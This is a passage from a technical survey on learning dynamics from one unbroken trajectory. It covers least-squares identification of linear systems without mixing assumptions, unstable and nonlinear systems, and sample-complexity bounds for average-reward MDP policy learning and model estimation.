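The self-normalised bound is useful after the run, but predicting the error beforehand also requires showing that the sum of squares is unlikely to be small. Proofs that rely on mixing do this by showing that the sum stays close to its expected value, which takes a longer run when the chain mixes slowly. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, noticed that a lower bound on the sum is enough, and that it follows from a much weaker property.

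The small-ball condition has three parameters: a block length k, a size ν and a probability p. It requires that, whatever has happened so far, the probability of |x| ≥ ν, averaged over the next k steps, is at least p. The state therefore cannot spend nearly all its time close to zero.

If the average probability is at least p, then with probability at least p/2 the state exceeds ν in at least a fraction p/2 of the block's steps. Such a block adds at least ν²pk/2 to the sum of squares. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, with probability at least 1 − exp(−np²/8), at least a fraction p/4 of the n blocks are of this kind. The sum is then at least ν²p²/8 times the total number of steps in the blocks, which is the lower bound.

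The linear system satisfies the condition for every a, because the noise added at each step keeps the state from concentrating near zero. Given the state at some time, the state i steps later is normally distributed, and a normal variable lies at least one standard deviation from zero with probability at least 0.3, whatever its mean. Longer blocks allow a larger ν because more noise accumulates, but there are fewer of them, which raises the probability of failure.

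The constants are very loose. With k = 1, ν = 1 and p = 0.3, the guaranteed sum after 1000 steps is only about 11, while the true sum at a = 0.9 is about 5260. Simchowitz and colleagues give a separate proof for one dimension, with better constants. Its 95% margin after 1000 steps is 0.136 at a = 0, 0.087 at a = 0.9 and 0.058 at a = 1. These margins are at least twice as wide as they need to be, but they shrink as mixing slows.

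With d state variables, a becomes a matrix A, and the condition must hold in every direction, so that no combination of the variables stays near zero. The theorem uses the matrix

Γ_k = I + AAᵀ + A²(A²)ᵀ + … + A^(k−1)(A^(k−1))ᵀ,

the covariance that noise of variance 1 builds up in k steps. If no eigenvalue of A exceeds 1 in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the operator norm (the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector) is at most a constant times

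√((d ln(d/δ) + ln det(Γ_T Γ_k⁻¹)) / (T·λ_min(Γ_k))).

Here λ_min(Γ_k) is the variance in the direction that the noise excites least, and T/k must be larger than a multiple of the bound's numerator. The mixing time does not appear in the bound. The difference between strongly and weakly excited directions matters only through the logarithm of the determinant, because the proof bounds the numerator of the estimation error relative to the sum of squares. An earlier analysis bounded that numerator and the sum of squares separately, and its result got worse as the system approached instability.

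### At the stability limit and beyond

At a = 1 the chain has no stationary distribution and no finite mixing time, but least squares works even better. The typical size of x_t grows like √t, so the sum of x_t² grows like T² and the error shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T. After 1000 steps the standard deviation of the error is about 0.003. But the error no longer approaches a normal distribution, so the usual margins of error do not apply.

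Above 1 the error shrinks exponentially. The state soon becomes a^t·Z, where the early noise determines Z. The numerator is then about a^T·Z·W, where the latest noise determines W, and the sum of squares is about a^(2T)·Z²/(a² − 1). The error is therefore about

(a² − 1)·a^(−T)·W/Z.

For normal noise, W and Z are independent normal variables with equal variances, so their ratio has the same heavy-tailed distribution as the error after two steps. At a = 1.1 and T = 100, the 95% margin is about 0.0002. The 99% margin is five times as wide, compared with 1.3 times for a normal distribution.

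Simchowitz and colleagues summarise the error in this regime as ln(1/δ)/|a|^T, which is too small when δ is small. Their explicit theorem is weaker, with T/4 in place of T in the exponent. Sarkar and Rakhlin (2018), in *Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems*, prove that for long enough runs the error must grow like 1/δ, up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the distribution of W/Z, since a run whose early noise nearly cancels has a small Z and little signal.

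### Two identical reactors

Sarkar and Rakhlin also give an example in which the least-squares estimate never converges to the true matrix. It corresponds to two identical reactors that do not influence each other, both with a = 1.1. An analyst who does not know that they are independent fits a 2 × 2 matrix to the pair of temperatures. The true matrix has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

Both deviations grow by the same factor, so the pair moves outwards almost exactly along a straight line, whose direction depends on the early noise. Along this line the estimate is excellent. Across it, the analyst has only the small distances of the pair from the line, and these distances are misleading. A distance that grew by 10% a minute would carry the pair away from the line, so each distance must be one that the later noise happens to cancel:

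q_t = −(ε_t/1.1 + ε_{t+1}/1.1² + ε_{t+2}/1.1³ + …),

where ε_t is the noise across the line. The state in this direction consists of future noise, so the products q_t·ε_t no longer have mean zero given q_t. The martingale argument holds for any direction fixed in advance, but only the whole run reveals this one.

In a long run, least squares applied to q gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, instead of 1.1. The fitted model predicts that a deviation in this direction will shrink by 9% a minute, when it actually grows by 10%, and a longer run does not correct the error. The estimated influence of one reactor on the other should therefore cluster near −0.095 and 0.095, but Sarkar and Rakhlin report clusters at −0.55 and 0.55 after 1000 simulated steps. The difference is probably due to rounding, because the states reach about 10⁴¹ and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps 16 digits. If rounding erases the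 distances from the line, the clusters move to ±1.1/2 = ±0.55, and the estimate is still inconsistent.

The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues does not cover this case, and its proof would not extend to it. The states are huge in every fixed direction, but ln det(Γ_T Γ_k⁻¹) grows in proportion to T, so no run is long enough to satisfy the theorem's condition.

Least squares works on unstable systems that are regular. *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017) defines a regular matrix as one in which every eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value has only one direction of eigenvectors. If the first reactor also heats the second, the matrix is regular, because one deviation grows slightly faster than the other and the direction of the pair keeps turning. For regular systems, Sarkar and Rakhlin show that the part that is learned most slowly determines how fast the error shrinks.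 The rate is 1/√T if any eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, and 1/T if some equal 1 in absolute value and the rest are larger.

The analyst could also change the method, for example by fitting each reactor separately, which brings back the one-dimensional case. *Statistical Consistency of Set-Membership Estimator for Linear Systems* (2019) studies an estimator that uses a known bound on the noise, and notes that another remedy, instrumental variables, fails when a system has both stable and unstable parts. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli showed in 2024 that unstable systems cause no difficulty if the true system is one of finitely many candidate models. If the true system is not among the candidates, the guarantee from a single trajectory weakens as the system approaches instability, according to *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set* (2026).

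### Recent results for linear systems

Zhou and Tu compared the best published bounds with the limiting distribution of the error and found that the bounds can overstate the squared error by a factor of d. In one example, the variables are independent and the i-th has coefficient √(1 − 1/i²). The total squared error over all entries of the matrix is about d·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/T, which is 32/T for 20 variables. The earlier bounds give 400/T because they are computed as if every variable were the least excited one. For this measure of error, Zhou and Tu's own bounds match the limit up to a constant if the system is stable and the run is long enough.

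Most of this work assumes noise with light tails. *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yang and Shin, 2026) assumes only that the p-th moment is finite for some p above 2, and proves an error bound of order T^(−1/2 + 1/p). With p = 4, halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps, compared with 4 times at the usual 1/√T rate. The proof uses blocks and exponential stability, so it depends on mixing again, and the bound loosens as the system nears instability. The typical error may shrink faster than the bound, since Zhou and Tu's limit has the 1/√T rate for any noise with finite variance.

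Measuring more often does not help either. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (2025) proves that for a continuous-time system, an error of order 1/√T in the running time T is unavoidable, whatever finite set of times the analyst observes. The one-dimensional formula shows why. If deviations decay at a rate θ and the analyst measures at short intervals h, then a = e^(−θh), and she has T/h records. The standard error of â is about h√(2θ/T). Dividing by h converts this to a standard error for θ of about √(2θ/T), which does not depend on h. For a decay rate of 0.1 per minute and 1000 minutes of data, this is about 0.014 per minute whether she measures every minute or every second.

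### Nonlinear systems

A nonlinear system may never reach the states that would reveal its parameters. Suppose a reactor follows the linear rule with a = 0.5, except that an extra reaction adds b·(x_t − 10) when the deviation x_t is above 10 degrees. The deviation has a standard deviation of 1.15, so it exceeds 10 with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ per step, and almost no log contains any information about b. In terms of the small-ball condition, the quantity that b multiplies is almost always exactly zero.

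One remedy is to drive the system with random inputs. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) considers systems that are unknown combinations of known functions and proves that the least-squares error shrinks at the rate 1/√T under a small-ball type of condition. Analytic functions, such as polynomials and sines, suit this condition because any that are zero on an interval are zero everywhere, but the extra reaction above 10 degrees is not analytic.

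If the form of the function is also unknown, the available guarantees again depend on mixing. Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco (2026), in *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory*, predict the next state with a flexible nonlinear model. They assume that the distance from the stationary distribution is at most Cρ^t after t steps, and the main term of their bound on the squared prediction error is proportional to (C/(1 − ρ))²/√T. The mixing factor (C/(1 − ρ))² comes from requiring the averages of the model's features along the run to be close to their long-run values, a step that the small-ball method avoids. The noise is still a martingale, and its contribution does not carry this factor. For a one-dimensional system whose drift can be as large as three standard deviations of the noise, 1/(1 − ρ) is several hundred, so the factor exceeds 100,000. Kachaiev and colleagues think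 the square is probably an artefact of the proof and that a single factor of 1/(1 − ρ) is closer to the truth.

Wang and Tyagi (2026), in *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory*, let the rule switch at random between several modes, as when a reactor switches between feedstocks. The mode at each step is drawn independently, and the learner sees which one is active. The error for mode i depends mainly on T·p_i, the expected number of steps in that mode, much as the error for a state-action pair depended on its visit count. Rare modes are therefore the hardest to learn. Wang and Tyagi also assume a form of stability that keeps the states from growing without limit.

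## Learning a good policy from one unbroken trajectory

In a finite MDP, the transitions recorded in a single run usually support the same error margins as transitions drawn from a simulator, but they are harder to collect. A simulator returns a successor of any state on request, while an agent that is never reset must travel to each state it wants to learn about. The steps it spends travelling count as much as the useful ones.

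Travel between states matters most when the agent must recommend a policy at the end. The agent aims for a high gain, which is the long-run average reward per step. The recommended policy's gain should be within ε of the best possible gain from every starting state, with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Travel times

The diameter D is the longest expected travel time from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. The weather chain has no choice of action, so its diameter is just the mean wait for a change, 100 hours. D is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.

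A weakly communicating MDP may also contain transient states, which the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. In the machine that breaks down permanently, states 1 and 2 are transient. Its log gives little information about p(1|2), but this does not matter here, because a finite stretch at the start of a run does not change the long-run average.

### Exploring with a fixed policy

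Lee and colleagues let the agent follow one fixed policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state. Under such a policy, the transition probabilities alone determine which states are recurrent, and the agent begins by finding these states.

Let t_hit be the expected time until the run reaches a recurrent state, from the worst starting state. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it has not reached one after e·t_hit steps is at most 1/e. The same argument then applies from its current state, so each further stretch of that length divides the bound by e. After ⌈e·t_hit⌉·⌈ln(1/δ)⌉ steps, the chance is at most δ. For a new pump whose running-in period lasts 10 days on average, and δ = 0.01, this is 28 × 5 = 140 days.

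The agent then records every state it visits. The same argument shows how long it must do this, with t_hit replaced by the covering time t_cov, the expected time until the run has visited every recurrent state, again from the worst start. For the weather chain, t_cov is 101 hours and the rule prescribes recording for 1,375 hours, although about 460 would be enough.

The sampling phase relies on the Hoeffding-type bound with a cap of M visits, which came up with the three-state chain and says little unless all M visits take place. The lemma therefore also gives a sufficient waiting time. With probability at least 1 − δ, every recurrent state has its M visits after

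e²(ln S + e)(t_cov + (M − 1)/d_min)·ln(1/δ)

steps, up to rounding, where d_min is the long-run share of time that the run spends in its rarest recurrent state. For the weather chain with M = 1000, the formula gives about 265,000 hours, while about 3,500 would do. An agent that simply waits until the counts are complete avoids this waste.

Lee and colleagues use these samples in a form of value iteration for average reward. Sweep k applies the undiscounted Bellman equation to the current values, then mixes in the starting values with weight 2/(k + 2). This mixing makes the error shrink like 1/k, so reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε sweeps. Every sweep uses fresh samples, so if each needed on the order of 1/ε² samples, the total would be on the order of 1/ε³.

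The SAVIC algorithm instead estimates only the change in the values since the previous sweep and adds it to the earlier estimates. The change at sweep k shrinks roughly like 1/k, and the number of samples needed is proportional to the square of the change, so the total is 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors. Each change is fixed before the agent collects the next batch, so the error of each batch has mean zero given the past, and the errors form a martingale difference sequence.

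The full bound for SAVIC is

t_hit + t_cov·Q/ε + Q²/(d_min·ε²),

where Q is the difference between the largest and smallest optimal values of a state-action pair, and d_min now refers to the rarest pair. The algorithm needs to know all these constants in advance. A variant for communicating MDPs, SAVIC+, does without them by waiting for its samples and doubling the number of sweeps until a test on its own estimates succeeds.

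The dependence on d_min can be severe. Suppose a combination lock has 20 states in a row and two actions. In each state but the last, one action moves a step forward and the other goes back to the beginning. In the last state, both actions go back to the beginning. The diameter is 19, but an agent that picks actions at random takes each action in the last state about once every two million steps. Recording each one a thousand times would take about two billion steps.

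For methods that adjust a policy gradually instead of estimating values, Lee and colleagues report a bound that scales as 1/ε⁴. This bound requires step sizes that grow at a rate set by a constant the agent must know. With fixed step sizes, the bound has terms up to 1/ε⁹.

Even the better rate treats some quantities as constants although they may depend on ε. The method gives every action a probability of at least α, which is proportional to ε. The bound contains C⁴, where C is the largest ratio between the shares of time that two policies meeting this minimum spend in the same state. With two states and the actions "stay" and "switch", C is (1 − α)/α, so the bound grows at least like 1/ε⁸.

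### What a simulator needs

The natural benchmark is the number of samples that a simulator must supply for the same task. It involves the bias h of an optimal policy, which solves

g + h(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a)·h(s')],

where g is the best gain. The bias span B, the largest value of h minus the smallest, is the total reward that an optimal agent gains in the long run by starting in the best state instead of the worst. If every calm hour earns 1, the weather chain has B = 50. In general B can be chosen to be at most D.

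*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2023) shows that about SAB/ε² simulator calls suffice if B is known. Tuynman and colleagues credit *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* (2022) with a worst-case lower bound of SAD/ε². The two rates are compatible because B and D are of the same order in the worst-case examples.

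Wang (2026) gives such an example in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*. It consists of many pairs of states, joined by a network of routes. In each pair, state x earns 1 and state y earns 0. Actions in x lead to y with probability 8/D, and y leads back with the same probability, so the gain is 1/2. One action in one pair may be an exception, leaving x with the slightly lower probability (8/D)(1 − 8ε). That action raises the gain to 1/(2 − 8ε), which is more than 2ε above 1/2, so the learner has to find it. For D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two probabilities are 0.08 and 0.0736. Telling them apart at δ = 0.01 takes on the order of 16,000 samples, and the learner has to check every action in every pair.

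B is not known in advance, and it cannot be estimated reliably either. Tuynman and colleagues describe an MDP with three states and two competing policies. B is 1/2 if one policy is better, and can be about 50 if the other is. When the gains of the two policies are nearly equal, finding out which is better can take arbitrarily many samples. They therefore use a simulator to estimate D within a factor of 4, and use the estimate as an upper bound on B. This gives a sample complexity of SAD/ε² for small ε without any prior knowledge.

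### Paying for travel

To run such a method on a trajectory, the agent needs a way to collect prescribed numbers of samples. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, treat every state that still lacks samples as a destination. The agent plans the shortest route to any of them, using the most favourable transition probabilities that its data allow, and follows this route until it arrives or until the visit count of some pair has doubled. On arrival it takes an action that lacks samples, and then it plans again. For n samples in total, this takes about

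nD + D^(3/2)·S²A

steps, up to logarithms. In the combination lock, the price is therefore at most about 19 steps per sample once the agent has learned the way, instead of two million.

When the learner does not choose the quotas, the factor D is necessary in the worst case. Tarbouriech and colleagues construct MDPs in which any strategy needs on the order of Σ_s b(s)·D_s steps, where b(s) is the quota for state s and D_s is the longest expected travel time to s.

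Tuynman and colleagues combine this collector with their simulator method, which needs about D/ε² samples of each of the SA state-action pairs. Each sample takes up to D steps to collect. The combined algorithm, Online-DFE, needs about SAD²/ε² + S²AD³ steps. They left open whether an agent on a single trajectory could reduce this to SAD/ε².

They also prove that no such agent can have a rate polynomial in S, A and B on every MDP. In their example, only one state earns a reward, and the process leaves it with a tiny probability. To return, the agent must take a specific sequence of actions, which it can learn only after it has left. With a simulator, it could sample the other states immediately. With 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is of order 4⁹/0.1, or about 2.6 million steps, while SAB/ε² is at most 40,000. D is enormous in this example because even an agent that tries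 to leave the rewarding state has to wait for the rare event.

Picking one of the policies a low-regret agent has used can fail to give a good policy here, although it works in problems with episodes. Tuynman and colleagues describe a system in which one policy earns more than another for the first N steps but has a much lower gain. N can be arbitrarily large and cannot be determined from S or A. An agent that kept to the lower-gain policy for N steps would look successful the whole time.

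### Requesting samples that are cheap to collect

Wang answers the open question for a large class of problems by choosing quotas that an ordinary run fills, instead of fixing the quotas first and travelling to fill them.

In a simple example, an MDP has two states with two identical actions each. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays put, and state 2 always leads back. An agent wants 4,000 records. If it asks for 1,000 of each state-action pair, it needs 2,000 visits to state 2, which take about 202,000 steps, or 50.5 per record. If it asks for records in the proportions in which the chain visits the states, 4,000 steps are enough. State 2 then supplies only about 40 records, but no policy spends more than 1% of its time there, so errors in its estimated transition probabilities have little effect.

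Let w be an allocation, the share of the requested records that goes to each pair, and let x be the long-run share of time that a policy spends at each pair. With M records in total, the variance of an estimate at pair i is proportional to 1/(Mw_i), so the average variance along the policy's path is proportional to Σ x_i/w_i. Wang calls the largest value of this sum over all policies the coverage of w. The collection time of w is the smallest number of steps per record in a steady run that supplies the requested proportions. In the example, both allocations have coverage 4, but their collection times are 50.5 and 1 steps per record.

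If the agent knew the transition probabilities, it could get the best of both by choosing, among all possible long-run shares, the w that maximises Σ ln w_i. At the maximum, moving w slightly towards any other x cannot increase the sum, so

Σ (x_i − w_i)/w_i ≤ 0, and therefore Σ x_i/w_i ≤ SA.

The coverage is thus SA, as it is for equal quotas. The cost is 1 because w is the long-run behaviour of a policy.

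The agent does not know the probabilities, so it begins with a pilot phase. In this phase it gives itself a reward of 1/(c + 1) for taking a pair that it has taken c times before. This reward is the slope of ln(c + 1), so the agent moves towards the same maximum. When the pilot ends, the agent sets each w_i in proportion to that pair's visit count plus 1. It then collects about Mw_i new records for each pair, with a reward for each visit to a pair that is still below this quota.

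The counts from a single run can be collected again quickly, even if the run is erratic and constantly changing, because a run leaves each state about as often as it enters it. Its counts are therefore already nearly a steady flow. They differ from one only by the starting and final states and the noise in the successors, which is a martingale. But the weights that measure the time needed to collect the counts again depend on the counts themselves, and a martingale bound requires weights fixed in advance. Wang shows that the weights can always come from a finite list that does not depend on the data, and takes a union bound over the list. After t steps, the time needed to collect the counts again is at most 5t/4 plus a term of order D·S, up to logarithms.

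After a long enough pilot, the quotas therefore require at most 1.5 steps per record in a steady run, and their coverage is within a logarithmic factor of SA. The agent does not know how long is enough, so it tries pilots and quotas of increasing size. After each attempt that fills its quotas, it computes a lower bound on the gain of its policy and an upper bound on the best gain, and stops when they differ by at most ε. These bounds are valid for any allocation, so a bad pilot wastes steps but does not cause a wrong answer.

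Conditioning on the quotas being filled would distort the records, as conditioning on ten visits did for the three-state chain. Wang therefore defines the bounds on the first entries of the pre-drawn lists.

The total number of steps, up to logarithms, is

D·Σ min(d_i, D) + SA(B + 1)/ε² + SAD/ε,

where d_i is the number of possible successors of pair i. The first term is the startup cost, for learning which records are cheap. The minimum appears because the agent uses, for each pair, the tighter of two bounds, one on the whole row and one for values fixed before each transition.

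The term SAD/ε comes from the steps before a policy settles into its long-run behaviour. Because this term contains D, the result does not contradict the impossibility result of Tuynman and colleagues.

The table compares the bounds for S = 20, A = 5, D = 100, B = 5 and ε = 0.01, assuming 20 possible successors for each state-action pair and omitting constants and logarithms. Wang derived the rate in the second row.

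| Method | Startup | Precision | Steps or calls in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuynman and colleagues, Online-DFE | S²AD³ | SAD²/ε² | 12 billion |
| Simulator planner with the collector of Tarbouriech and colleagues | S²AD^(3/2) | SAD(B + 1)/ε² | 602 million |
| Wang | D·Σ min(d_i, D) | SA(B + 1)/ε² + SAD/ε | 7.2 million |
| Simulator with B known, Zurek and Chen | none | SAB/ε² | 5 million |

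### Where the rates match

Since B is at most D, Wang's precision terms are at most of order SAD/ε², the simulator's worst-case rate. Learning from one trajectory therefore has the same worst-case rate as learning from a simulator, up to logarithms, whenever the startup term is no larger than SAD/ε². Wang proves this for ε up to 1/32, at least 12 states and 3 actions, and a diameter that is not too small. The proof also requires ε² min(S, D) ≤ 1, unless every state-action pair has at most two successors.

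When ε is 1/32 or smaller, this condition can fail only if S and D are both above 1,024. For example, with S = D = 10,000 and ε = 1/32, the startup phase takes about ten times SAD/ε² samples. When the condition fails, it is unknown whether a trajectory requires more samples than a simulator, or whether a better pilot would remove the difference.

The match holds for the hardest problem with a given S, A and limit on D. In a particular MDP, learning from a trajectory can still take far more samples, as the example with the single rewarding state shows. Wang also assumes that the agent knows the rewards and has to learn only the transitions.

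### One agent, many periods, no resets

Some tasks have no resets but still divide into periods of fixed length. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) considers an electricity company that switches many water heaters on and off to balance supply and demand. The company cannot reset the heaters each morning, so each day's policy should return the distribution of their temperatures to what it was at the start of the day. The company does not know the transition probabilities, and its losses may change arbitrarily from day to day.

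The analysis compares the visits on a given day with the visits expected under that day's policy, starting from the distribution ρ of all heaters. If the observed heater starts from ρ independently of the past, the differences have mean zero given the earlier days. They therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies.

The argument fails for a single agent because today continues from yesterday's last state, which is known. In the weather chain, suppose that ρ gives calm weather probability 1/2, but the last hour of yesterday was calm. The first hour of today is then calm with probability 0.99, so the average number of calm visits in that hour under ρ, minus the actual number, has a mean of −0.49 instead of zero. The transition estimates are unaffected, because the successors at each visit are still fresh draws, but the step from average visits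 to actual ones fails. Comparing with the average visits from yesterday's last state would restore the mean of zero, but the losses in this problem are defined with respect to ρ.

Marin Moreno and colleagues observe one randomly chosen agent out of several in each period, and argue that a second independent agent is enough to solve the problem. But with two agents, the same one is chosen on consecutive days half the time. In the weather example, the mean would still be about −0.25. Independence requires a new agent each day, or a population so large that repeats hardly matter. They do say that the number of agents must be large enough, and that in practice an agent could be reused once the system's state barely depends on its past. They prove a regret bound of order T^(3/4) over T periods for several agents, and leave the case of one agent open.

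### Estimating the whole model

An agent may also want an accurate model for its own sake, for instance because the rewards are not yet known. It should then try to make its worst row as accurate as possible, and rows differ in how hard they are to estimate. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *κ-EXPLORER*, measure the difficulty of a row by

c(s,a) = Σ √(p(s'|s,a)·(1 − p(s'|s,a))).

The expected L1 error of an estimated row of transition probabilities after n independent draws is at most c/√n, where c depends on the row. For running a pump in condition 1, c is 1.39, so 1000 draws give an expected error of at most 0.044. If servicing the pump returns it to condition 1 with probability 0.99 and leaves it in condition 2 otherwise, c is 0.20 for the servicing row. Making the two bounds equal then requires about 49 times as many records of running as of servicing.

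A simulator could sample in exactly this ratio, but on a trajectory the dynamics limit which visit shares are possible. The algorithm, κ-Explorer, works in episodes. In each one it assigns every pair the reward (c/√d)^κ, where d is the pair's share of visits so far, and follows a policy that maximises this reward under the most favourable model its data allow. A larger κ concentrates effort on the pair with the largest c/√d. When the rarest pair has a share of 0.001, the theorem requires κ of at least 73 to bring the limiting value of the largest c/√d within a factor of 1.1/0.9, about 1.22, of the best possible. With κ = 3 and different weights, the objective becomes the average error, which earlier work had studied.

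The episode schedule makes the remaining gap shrink like t^(−1/3) after t steps. Episode m lasts on the order of m² steps, so its visit shares differ from their long-run values by about 1/m, and the first m episodes together take on the order of m³ steps. The constants grow quickly with κ, and the proof applies only after an unspecified number of episodes, so the guarantee mainly concerns very long runs.

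The proof has two weak points. The theorem assumes only a communicating MDP, but the lemma that relates visit counts to long-run shares assumes reversible chains with a spectral gap, and many communicating MDPs have neither property under the policies involved. The lemma also applies Hoeffding's inequality to the actions taken in a state as if the number of visits were fixed, when it is random. A union bound over the possible counts fixes this and adds only a logarithmic factor, which the stated rate already omits.

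The formula c/√n assumes a fixed number of independent draws, and Gu and colleagues use it only to decide where the agent should go. For the finished model, an agent can use the confidence intervals that hold at every visit count. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead compute how many records each row needs and send their collector to get them. Their method requires a communicating MDP but no assumption about mixing.
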